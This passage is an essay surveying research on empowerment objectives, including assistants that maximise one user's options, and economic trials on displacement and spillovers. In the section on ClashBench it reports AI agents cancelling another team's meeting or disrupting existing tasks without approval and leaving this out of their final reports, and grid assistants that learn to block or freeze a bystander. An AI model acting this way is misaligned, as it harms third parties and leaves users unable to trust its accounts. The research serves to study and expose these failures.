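When the algorithm measures Ana's power, it also treats Ben as a source of noise, and when it chooses her action, it assumes that he does nothing at that moment. Ana therefore gets no credit for options that need his cooperation.

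### Two pendulums tied together

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own hinge and tries to control only its own angle. A pendulum balanced upright responds strongly to small pushes, so the upright position has high empowerment.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together. Neither did so when its maximum torque was below about 0.5 in the simulation's units.

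Shah and colleagues call the second result cooperation, but neither agent gives any weight to the other's empowerment. Each agent also generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated a weak one. So in this model, only the weaker agent's own strength protects it, and the stronger agent would usually gain empowerment if its partner became weaker.

When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum got upright over a much wider range of strengths than when both agents were selfish. The stronger the right-hand agent was, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still get its pendulum upright. A strong partner can thus be the weaker agent's main obstacle or its main support, depending on whose empowerment it maximises.

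### A flock that splits in two

The larger experiment used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed across a flat space whose edges wrap around. By default, each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. Under this rule alone, the whole flock ends up moving the same way, and average empowerment falls steadily because no agent can easily change its own direction.

Shah and colleagues then let each agent also steer to increase its own empowerment. The flock formed a band of two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher than under the default rule. A standard measure of alignment, which is 1 when all agents move the same way and 0 when their directions cancel out, stayed near 0.

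Unlike the norm of fixed slots at the bridge, following neighbours reduces the flock agents' empowerment, because this measure includes no benefit from moving in the same direction.

The result also depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues compare it with a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents had a very similar objective, but they stayed together and moved in the same direction. So neither result is a reliable guide to what people would do if they all sought more options.

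In a variation with 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose. The leader moved in the opposite direction to the others, which aligned with each other and gave up much of their own freedom to turn. An assistant that serves one person among several could have a similar effect if it could direct the others.

### Rewards for influence and penalties for power

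*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) changes what each agent maximises so that groups work together better. It uses transfer empowerment, which measures how much one agent's action could influence what another does next. If Ana can give any of four signals and Ben reliably responds differently to each, her transfer empowerment over him is 2 bits. Adding this measure or a joint version of it to the ordinary reward helped agents learn faster and succeed more often in three cooperative tasks. But the measure doesn't account for whether Ben's response is good for him, and it would be high if he obeyed Ana's every order.

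Joint empowerment measures what all the agents' combined actions can determine, as if they were one agent. Belikov (2026), in the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that agents who each maximise their own empowerment don't automatically maximise joint empowerment. He gives no experiment, but Capdepuy's collaborative model supports the claim, since two agents with the same interests can settle on 0.16 bits each.

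Belikov also shows that high individual empowerment scores can be worthless. If two agents take turns sending one of eight messages, and each always echoes the message it receives, then each can determine the other's reply. Each therefore has 3 bits of empowerment, although they achieve nothing else.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise power instead of rewarding it. They define a teammate's power over you as the reward you would lose if the teammate took its most harmful action for one step. In one of their games, a trusting action earns 3 points but leaves you with 0 if the other player attacks, while a cautious action always earns 2. With a penalty of λ points per point of power, trusting is worth 3 − 3λ, so caution is better once λ exceeds 1/3. The penalty is equivalent to expecting an attack with probability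 λ. Li and Dennis use this equivalence to prove that an equilibrium exists for any λ.

This measure gives the right answer for the slave with a kind master, because the master could do great harm in a single step, however unlikely that is. But calculating it requires knowing what each agent wants.

### Without norms, bargaining or exit

These simulations can disprove the general claim that everyone will end up with more options if each person pursues their own. The competitive model is a counterexample, even though its agents know exactly what state the world is in. The simulations can't show how often real situations resemble the bathroom rather than the well, because their designers chose the rules.

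The agents also lack most of the means people use to avoid bad equilibria. In Capdepuy's competitive model, an agent's action can depend only on the present state, so Ana can't punish Ben for what he did last time or reward him for restraint. Both would more than double their empowerment if they could enforce a rule requiring each to leave the other more control. People who met in this situation every day would have a strong reason to establish such a rule, but we can't learn from the model whether they would succeed.

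The agents also can't make deals. Ana gains no empowerment by helping Ben out of the well, but a real person in Ben's position could offer to pay her or promise to help her another time. Bargaining would probably get him out, though perhaps on harsh terms, since he has no empowerment until she agrees.

Unlike the weaker pendulum, which can't untie the tendon, people can sometimes leave an employer or a partner who dominates them. Li and Dennis come closest to modelling this when they describe workers who can form an efficient assembly line or work separately. Those who work separately produce less, but no single teammate can stop everyone's work. How much the option to leave protects someone depends on what they could do alone, and Hale's worker, who owns no land or tools, could do very little.

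## Simulations of AI assistants that serve one person among several

The weaker of the two pendulums was most likely to get upright when the stronger agent acted to raise its partner's empowerment. Researchers have also built AI assistants that act to raise their user's empowerment. But most people share their surroundings with others whom their assistant doesn't serve. In simulations with one such bystander, the assistant often reduced the bystander's options while expanding its user's.

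Maximising someone's empowerment makes most sense when nobody can say in advance what help they will need. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner's *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* gives the example of caregiving, where the aim may be to support a person's broad autonomy rather than to complete a particular task.

The method dates from about 2016, when Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied it to characters that accompany the player in a computer game. Du and colleagues (2020) replaced empowerment with something easier to compute, the variance of the places a person would reach by moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) counted the states a person could reach, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate empowerment in settings with too many states to list. According to *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025),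 the last three studies either left other people out or treated them as opponents.

An assistant that ignores other people can be less useful even to its own user. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who works with researchers on assistive robots, has said that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier.

### When an assistant disempowers a bystander

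Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if his empowerment falls while the user's rises from the first five rounds of the assistant's training to the last five. An untrained assistant acts more or less at random, so this amounts to comparing the trained assistant with a random one. They also make that comparison directly.

Suppose a robot and a box are keeping Ana in a corner, and Ben is in the hallway next to that corner. The robot can do one of three things. The numbers of bits here are made up.

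| What the robot does | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 3 |
| Pushes the box into the hallway | 3 | 1 |
| Steps aside | 3 | 3 |

A robot that picked one of these at random would leave Ben with 2.33 bits on average. Compared with that average, pushing the box disempowers him and stepping aside doesn't.

A robot that maximises only Ana's empowerment is certain to disempower Ben if every action that is best for her leaves him with less empowerment than he would have if the robot acted at random. This would happen here if the robot couldn't step aside, or if stepping aside left Ana with 2.99 bits instead of 3. With the numbers in the table, pushing the box and stepping aside are equally good for Ana, so the robot has no reason to prefer stepping aside, the harmless action.

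This condition doesn't mention what Ana and Ben want. He can lose options to her assistant even if their goals are entirely compatible.

### Four assistants on a small grid

Yang and colleagues built small grid worlds with walls, boxes and a hallway that only one person can pass at a time. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square. They can share the same square, so neither one's success costs the other anything. Neither can move the boxes, and the assistant doesn't know their goals. There are four versions of the assistant:

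- a robot on the grid that can push and pull the boxes next to it;
- a robot that can only push, and so may do damage it can't undo;
- an assistant without a body that can move any box by one square;
- the same bodiless assistant with the extra power to freeze the bystander for four steps.

The user and the bystander first learn to reach their goals while the assistant acts at random. The program then holds their behaviour fixed and trains the assistant, rewarding it for the user's estimated empowerment. The program estimates this empowerment by having the user move at random and measuring how much information her moves carry about where she ends up.

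This estimate is a lower bound on the user's empowerment, which assumes the best possible mix of actions. Yang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the influence of her actual behaviour, but that isn't right in general. Someone who always takes the same route has no influence in this sense, since an observer who already knows her route learns nothing from her moves.

They also trained assistants on three simpler measures from the earlier work. One was the variance of the user's final position, which can be larger when she has fewer options. If she could reach either of two squares six steps apart, she would have 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 9. If she could reach any square in a 3 × 3 block, she would have 3.17 bits but a variance of 1.33.

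All four measures led the assistant to disempower the bystander in one example grid for each version of the assistant, so the main result did not depend on the choice of measure. The first grid resembles the example with Ana and Ben. The assistant learned to block the hallway with the box, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. It could have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did.

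The less capable assistant, a robot that could only push, helped the user less than the more capable one did but harmed the bystander about as much.

The assistant that could freeze the bystander learned to do so without being instructed to stop anyone. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose as the freezing increased. Freezing probably helps because people can't walk through each other, so a moving bystander makes it harder to predict where the user's moves will take her.

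Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and goals around in the first grid to make 110 variations. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including some where the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box into place.

The result of 106 out of 110 is weak evidence of how common the harm is, because all the variations share a layout that Yang and colleagues designed to show it. They acknowledge that the harm doesn't occur in every layout and that it requires a bottleneck, such as the narrow hallway. The user also starts trapped in a corner, which makes the contrast between the two people as strong as possible, although they say the harm can arise without this.

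The figure also counts layouts, so it doesn't measure how much power the bystander lost. A layout where he loses access to one square counts the same as one where he can't move at all.

### Problems with the comparison

An assistant that acts at random is an odd standard for judging harm, because it sometimes helps people by accident. Suppose Ben starts out trapped, with 0 bits of empowerment, and a random assistant would free him a quarter of the time, giving him 2 bits. He would have 0.5 bits on average with the random assistant and none with an assistant that attends only to Ana. By the paper's definition, Ana's assistant has disempowered him, but most people would say it failed to help him, since he is no worse off than he would be with no assistant.

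The opposite error is also possible. If Ben starts out free with 2 bits and a random assistant would trap him a quarter of the time, that assistant would leave him with 1.5 bits on average. Ana's assistant could then reduce him to 1.6 bits without disempowering him by this definition. Comparing Ana's assistant with one that does nothing would avoid both errors, but would never count a failure to help as harm.

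The estimate of empowerment covers only a fixed number of future steps. Suppose it covers three, and Ben is in a long hallway where he can move left, move right or stay at each step. The table shows how boxes in the hallway would affect his score.

| Where the boxes are | Estimate with random moves (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 2.53 | 2.81 |
| Next to him on one side | 1.62 | 2 |
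| Next to him on both sides | 0 | 0 |
| Four squares away on both sides | 2.53 | 2.81 |

In the last row Ben can never leave the hallway, but his score is the same as if there were no boxes. The assistant plans further ahead, because it maximises the user's empowerment over time. But it scores each future moment by what can be done from there in a limited number of steps. In a real building, an estimate that covered only a few steps would leave out most of what people can do.

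The bystander's behaviour never changes once the assistant starts training. He learned to get around while boxes moved at random, and he keeps acting that way when the assistant starts blocking the hallway on purpose. A real person would learn to leave the hallway before the assistant arrived, or would ask somebody to move the box. The simulation therefore probably overstates the lasting harm from actions that people can avoid or undo. Adaptation would help less against actions they can't avoid or undo, such as a freeze.

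The simulated people also have no social norms, such as a right of way in the hallway or a rule that whoever moves a box must put it back. Yang and colleagues suggest that future assistants could combine empowerment with such norms or with what they infer about people's goals.

The two people also never need each other's help to reach the goal, so they have no joint options to lose, and the experiments can't show how an assistant would treat such options.

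### Adding the bystander's empowerment

Yang and colleagues tried a simple remedy, training the assistant to maximise the equally weighted sum of the two people's empowerment. This worked better than they expected, as they had predicted it would solve only part of the problem. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest.

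These numbers are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix reports that the bystander's empowerment rose in 51 of the 106 layouts (48%) and that the bystander was still disempowered in the other 55. In either case the changes were small. Compared with a random assistant, the bystander's empowerment was about 2% higher in the layouts where it rose and about 0.6% lower in the others, and the 0.6% drop wasn't significant.

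With this protection, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 layouts than with an assistant that served only her, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original grid, though, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

Equal weights don't guarantee that the bystander keeps his empowerment. Suppose the robot in the example can't step aside and must either stay where it is or push the box. Pushing gives Ana and Ben 4 bits in total and staying gives them 3, so the robot pushes, and Ben drops from 3 bits to 1. It would leave the box alone only if Ben's bits counted for more than 1.5 times as much as Ana's. If the robot can step aside, any positive weight on Ben's empowerment protects him. Much of the harm in the first grid could have been avoided in this way, so a small weight might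 have prevented it with little loss of empowerment for the user, but Yang and colleagues tested only equal weights.

With equal weights, the user's share of the total weight also shrinks as the number of people grows. With 20 bystanders, the assistant would take 1.9 bits from Ana to give each bystander 0.1 bits. Few people would buy such an assistant. If the bystanders together had the same weight as Ana instead, each would count a twentieth as much as Ana, and the assistant could take 3 bits from Ben whenever Ana gained more than 0.15 bits.

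An inequality-averse rule such as Heitzig and Potham's would give more weight to whoever has the least empowerment. In the example where the robot can't step aside, their rule with ξ = 1 also favours pushing the box, because Ana would otherwise have no choice. If more people were in the hallway, each with as much to lose as Ben, the plain sum would favour leaving the box alone once there were two of them, and Heitzig and Potham's rule would do so once there were three.

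A ban on reducing any bystander's options would protect each bystander separately, but in a crowded place almost anything the assistant did would take an option away from someone, so it might hardly be able to act.

Calculating a bystander's empowerment is also difficult in practice, because the assistant has to know what the bystander can do. Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant would know this about everyone around it. A hospital robot might have a good model of the nurse it works for but almost no model of a visitor.

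### The population rule remains untested

Heitzig and Potham's own grid experiment, reported in 2025, had only one human, who was behind a locked door she couldn't open. The robot had no information about which square she wanted to reach, or whether she had a particular goal at all, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

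This shows that their measure of individual power can produce useful help, including the last step, which a robot that only opened doors might have missed. Because the simulation involved only one person, it can't show whether their rule for combining people's power protects the weak. The robot's reward used ξ = 1 for aversion to inequality between people and η = 1.1 to discourage trading one period's power for another's. For one person, the reward depends only on the product of ξ and η, so raising ξ would have had the same effect as raising η.

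A second person would be enough for a first test. The robot might have time to open only one of two doors, with a person who has few squares behind one and a person who has many behind the other. Repeating the experiment with different values of ξ would show whether the robot's choices change as the theory predicts. Heitzig and Potham called for tests in large environments with real human subjects.

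No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared since. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of the 2026 version of their theory to a companion paper, and the random environments used by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also have only one human. Larger simulations have become possible, but not yet for this question. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game, and one resulting behaviour was building a house.

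### AI agents that push other tasks aside

Something like the blocked hallway also happens with the AI agents that people use for work. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another task was already using. In one case, a user wanted a room with eight seats for a client meeting, but the only suitable room was booked for another team's recurring meeting. The agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room, sent the invitations and told its user only that the booking had succeeded.

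The benchmark has 268 cases. Most concern computing resources such as memory, disk space and locked files, and 20 concern everyday things such as rooms, calendars and travel plans. To make sure each conflict was real, Xie and colleagues checked that the new task worked when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the existing task held it, and worked again after the resource was released. They then tested 17 AI models, using three programs that give a model its tools.

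In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task while the existing one failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for the safest combination of model and program to 61.2% for the worst. The rate was 26.9% in the everyday cases.

These agents were following instructions, not maximising anyone's empowerment, so harm to third parties isn't limited to assistants that maximise empowerment. What counts as harm is also clearer here than in the grids, because the existing task was working before the agent arrived, and its failure is a loss compared with having no agent.

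Agents did less damage when the resource could be shared. The existing task failed in 13.9% of runs where two tasks could run side by side at lower speed, and in 54.5% of runs where a lock or reservation let only one task hold the resource. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that harm to bystanders depends on bottlenecks. It also suggests that adding capacity, like a second lane on the bridge, would prevent some of the harm without changing the agents.

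The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the other task anyway. In the runs where they reported the conflict, they interfered before the user had decided anything 65.6% of the time, and stopped and left the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time.

A sentence asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work reduced the rate of successful takeovers only to 38.2%. Permitting it to stop other processes raised the rate by about six percentage points. Neither instruction had much effect on how often agents noticed the conflict, so the instructions mainly changed what agents did about it.

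Users often had no chance to object afterwards either. In 31.9% of successful deliberate takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done. A user who would gladly have moved her client meeting to another day would not have learned that someone else had lost a room.

A reservation is an option that exists because other people respect it. The simulated grids had no such options, so *ClashBench* adds evidence that assistants serving one person may also break norms that protect others. But it measures whether tasks survive, not how much people can still do. A cancelled meeting counts the same whether the team can easily meet next door or has lost its only chance to meet that month.

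Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Every case was designed to contain a conflict, and the agents could act without anyone's approval. In most companies, a colleague would also notice the missing meeting and complain, which might get the room back and make the user more careful next time.

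## Studies of people whose options were widened or restricted

Real people adapt, unlike the bystander in the grid simulations. Someone who loses one chance may soon find another, so we can't learn from a model how large such losses are in practice. Economists can measure them in randomised trials, provided they also follow the people who get no help.

### Job-search help in France

In 2007, the French labour ministry decided to pay private agencies to help unemployed graduates find work. Each participant had a caseworker to meet every week, and an agency could earn up to €2,100 for each participant who found a job of at least six months and was still working six months later. The usual way to test such a programme is to offer it to a random half of the job seekers in each town and compare the two halves. But suppose Ana is offered help and Ben is not, and she takes a job he would otherwise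 have had. The comparison then shows a benefit from the programme, although the town has no more jobs than before.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that could detect such effects. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, a lottery set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered the programme at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with a different share for each market. A second lottery chose who would receive the offers. The researchers could then compare people who lost the second lottery with people in markets where nobody received an offer.

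The trial covered people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had been looking for stable work for six months or more. Eight months after the lotteries, 21,431 of them answered a survey, and most of the analysis concerns the 11,806 who had not reported a job at the start. In markets without the programme, 37.6% of this group had a stable job by then, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months. The table shows how the programme changed that share, in percentage points.

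| Job markets | Offered help, compared with neighbours who got no offer | No offer, compared with markets without the programme | Offered help, compared with markets without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.5 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| Weak | +6.6 | −7.7 | −1.1 |
| All others | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

(The first row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) An ordinary trial would have produced only the first column, in which the programme looks most useful in weak markets. The figures for weak markets cover people in high-unemployment regions who entered the trial between April and July 2008 and were looking for work as the recession began. The other columns show that people there who were offered the programme did no better than they would have without it, and were ahead of their neighbours only because their neighbours had fallen behind.

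Crépon and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how employers respond when people search harder. Nobody loses if firms create jobs for the extra applicants, but if the number of jobs is nearly fixed, as in a recession, better searching mostly changes who gets them. A job is then a positional option, like a morning crossing on the one-lane bridge, and new vacancies reduce the conflict as a second lane would.

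Crépon and colleagues also estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found a stable job because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 job seekers around them missed out on one. A trial that ignored the effect on other job seekers would have put the gain at 57 jobs. The net loss of 12 jobs is so uncertain that the true figure could easily be zero, and the researchers warn against taking it too seriously.

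Other parts of the evidence are weaker. If the programme displaced people, the losses should grow with the share of job seekers who got help, but the trial didn't detect this. It was unlikely to, because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share offered help from 25% to 75% changed the treatment of less than a tenth of young job seekers. The losses also fell mainly on men (4.3 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.0 for women), and the researchers have no firm explanation for this. They had no data on older or less educated job seekers, who may have lost jobs too.

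The displacement was temporary. After a year, people with and without an offer were about equally likely to have stable work, so the programme mostly changed who found a job first. A measure of power that discounts delay, as goal-attainment capability does, would count those months without work as a smaller loss than never getting the job.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

A programme can also help people who aren't in it. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied grants of about $1,000 each that the charity GiveDirectly gave to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. This was about three quarters of what such a household spends in a year. Only households with thatched roofs qualified, about a third of the total.

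This trial also had two lotteries. The first decided whether two thirds or one third of the villages in each zone would get money, and the second picked the villages. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof received the transfer. The researchers could then see how people fared when more or less money arrived nearby.

About a year and a half after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme. In dollars adjusted for local prices, that was $335 a year, almost the same as the $339 increase among recipients, who had probably spent much of their money before the survey. Net gifts to non-recipients rose by only $9, and non-recipients didn't borrow more. Instead they earned more, mostly in wages. Recipients spent their money at local businesses, whose revenue rose by 65% in the villages that received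 transfers and by 48% in the others.

Higher prices could have cancelled these gains, but prices rose by only 0.1% on average and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Egger and colleagues speculate that local businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour, so it could serve more people without hiring anyone or buying equipment.

The shopkeeper's extra sales are joint options, because she can make them only if somebody else has money to spend. Counting only what she can guarantee by herself would leave them out, as it did with the safe with two keys.

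Spare capacity seems to have had opposite effects in the two countries. In France, there were more job seekers than jobs, so helping some people search let them take jobs that others would have got. In Kenya, shops and workers had too few customers to keep them busy, and the transfers brought them more business. The French programme would probably have done less harm if it had been combined with a measure that encouraged employers to hire, though neither trial tested that combination.

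The Kenyan gains went disproportionately to people who were already better off. Most of the extra spending by non-recipients came from households too well off to qualify, and asset inequality within villages rose slightly. The estimated total effect, about $2.50 of local output for each dollar given, is imprecise. The data clearly rule out a negative effect but only weakly rule out an effect below one dollar. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board.

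The money came from donors outside the area, so the trial can't show what would happen if a government taxed some villagers to fund transfers to others.

### Preferring to be ahead

People can lose rank without losing a job or money. If a neighbour's income doubles and yours stays the same, you can still buy everything you could before, but your income ranks lower. In surveys, people have said how much they would pay to avoid such a drop in rank.

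In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. They would earn $50,000 a year while everybody else earned $25,000, or $100,000 while everybody else earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than everybody else.

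People cared about rank more for some things than for others. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* reviews this survey and reports that people cared most about rank in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least about rank in vacation time. A later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, found that health and safety were among the things for which rank mattered least. Rank also mattered more for good things, such as restaurant meals, than for bad ones, such as potholes.

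These rankings of goods are not settled. In the newer survey, relative position also mattered for vacations and insurance, which earlier writers had treated as non-positional. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that survey answers depend on the survey's design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they care more about real income than rank. The two-world question is also artificial, since nobody gets to choose what everyone else earns. The figure of one half comes from a sample of health researchers and students, who may not be representative of the population.

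People may also want only a small lead. The University of Vermont summed up later research by Solnick with the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses". Wanting a small lead still causes conflict, because two neighbours can't both be ahead. But giving one of them a small lead would disadvantage the other less than giving them a large one.

The surveys pose a problem for any measure of options, and more data won't solve it. If money buys loaves at a fixed price, halving a large income lowers individual power by about 1 bit. Being richer than the neighbours is only one of many possible goals, so it adds little to individual power, which would nearly always be higher in the world with $100,000. Half of the respondents instead chose the world where they had half as much but were richer than their neighbours. A designer could say the measure tracks what people are able to do, not what they would like,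 but then it will sometimes rank two worlds in the opposite order from the people living in them.

The survey results are more helpful for deciding when people's gains can simply be added up. If people care little about having better health or safer streets than others, making everyone healthier or safer takes hardly anything away from anybody. Giving everyone more praise from supervisors would be worth much less, since part of the value of praise lies in others getting less of it.

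### Rules that groups enforce themselves

When farmers share an irrigation canal or fishers share a lake, each can take more only by leaving less for the rest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how such groups limit their own use without a government forcing them to. She and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner ran laboratory experiments on this for *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992).

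Groups of eight students decided how to split tokens between a private investment, which paid a fixed return, and a shared resource. The resource paid more at first, but each additional token lowered the return on everyone's tokens there. When students had plenty of tokens and could neither talk to nor punish each other, they earned only about a fifth of the profit the resource could have given the group.

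Talking helped a lot, even though the students' agreements weren't binding. Groups that could talk repeatedly earned nearly three quarters of the possible profit. When students couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine one another, the resource yielded over a third of the possible profit, but less than a tenth remained after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that talked and chose to set up their own system of fines did best. They kept about nine tenths of the possible profit, because they rarely had to fine anybody.

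In later experiments by Marco Janssen and colleagues (2010), participants harvested a resource that regrew over time and was spread across a landscape. They again paid to punish each other, but this raised the harvest only when they could also communicate. Fixed slots on the bridge would probably work the same way. Ana and Ben would first have to agree who crosses when, and fines would mainly help them keep to that agreement.

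In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace gave some members of a group more effective punishments than others. These groups cooperated about as well as comparable groups whose members were equally powerful. The stronger members contributed about as much as the weaker ones, but they punished more and earned more money. The group's total contributions alone would not reveal this difference.

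The researchers measured earnings in both kinds of experiment. A fine takes money from a player without removing any of her moves, so these results show whether enforcing a rule makes it worth having, but not how many options people have left.

### Stronger and weaker AI agents in one market

The experimenter decides who has the stronger punishments in the laboratory, but in markets where AI agents bargain for people, those with better models may have the advantage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this with 69 of the company's employees. Each had $100 to spend and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting them again.

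Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everybody had the company's strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Only one copy, in which everybody had Opus, was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods.

| Effect of having the stronger agent | Size |
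|---|---|
| Deals completed | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median item sold for $12, so a better agent was worth about a fifth of a typical price to either side. One seller's agent got $65 for a broken folding bike when it ran on Opus, and $38 from the same buyer when it ran on Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people with the weaker model probably couldn't have compensated by giving tougher instructions.

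The price differences are gains at the other side's expense, dollar for dollar. The additional deals are harder to interpret. A sale is a joint option that can leave both sides better off, and a stronger agent may find sales that a weaker one would miss. But the stronger agent may also reach a buyer before somebody else's agent does. Comparing people within one market can't separate these possibilities, for the same reason that an ordinary trial couldn't have found the displacement in France. Comparison with a market where everybody had the weaker model would help, but Anthropic's design didn't include one.

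Participants barely noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the stronger agents' deals 4.05 on average and the weaker agents' deals 4.06. Among the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the stronger agent's results and 11 preferred the weaker agent's. If the model made no difference to preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

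This doesn't prove that people can't notice. A test with only 28 people would miss a moderate preference, and somebody may reasonably care more about which books they got than about paying $2 extra for them. Still, Anthropic showed the participants the results from all four markets side by side, and an ordinary customer who sees only her own deals would have even less information.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a much larger study of AI use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition doesn't depend on how many options a person has, so a prisoner with almost none can count as empowered if he sees his situation clearly and acts as he thinks right.

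Severe risks of this kind were rare. The most common one, that a conversation would leave the user with a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, so here too, satisfaction is a poor guide to who is worse off.

The study covers effects on the user, not on third parties. Some conversations could clearly have affected others, as when Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. But Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, which describe the other person only from the user's side. Researchers would have to follow both people, as the French trial followed the neighbours, to learn whether the other person lost a friend or a chance to explain.

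### What a chance of a job is worth in bits

These researchers measured jobs, spending, profits, prices or stated preferences. None of them counted people's options or compared rules for adding them up. The French figures come closest to the data required for Heitzig and Potham's measure. Most people in the trial were trying to find work, so the share who had a stable job within eight months is a rough estimate of their goal-attainment capability for that one goal.

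Suppose that having such a job and not having one are the only two goals, and that anyone can avoid having one. A job seeker in a market without the programme then has a 37.6% chance of achieving the first goal and 0.19 bits of individual power. Someone who got no offer in a market with the programme has 0.17 bits, while someone who got an offer still has 0.19. These numbers leave out nearly everything a job makes possible, such as renting a flat or moving to another city, so they don't measure how much power people lost.

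Even so, they show how the rules would treat displacement. Suppose two job seekers each have a 38% chance of finding work, and a counsellor can raise one person's chance to 50% by lowering the other's to 26%. The expected number of jobs stays the same, but the sum of their individual power rises from 0.39 to 0.42 bits because the measure rewards reliability. P also rises at the recommended setting, ξ = 1, and falls only when ξ is above about 3. An AI system using ξ = 1 could therefore approve of a programme that improved some people's chances of work by reducing other people's chances by the same amount.

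The Kenyan results don't distinguish between the rules in this way. Recipients and non-recipients both gained on average, which would probably count as an improvement under both a plain sum and a rule that favours the weak. The averages don't show whether the result would pass a ban on losses, because some households could have lost even though the average rose. The French trial also can't identify who lost out. It can show that about two in every hundred job seekers without an offer missed out on a stable job, but nobody can observe which of them would have had one otherwise.
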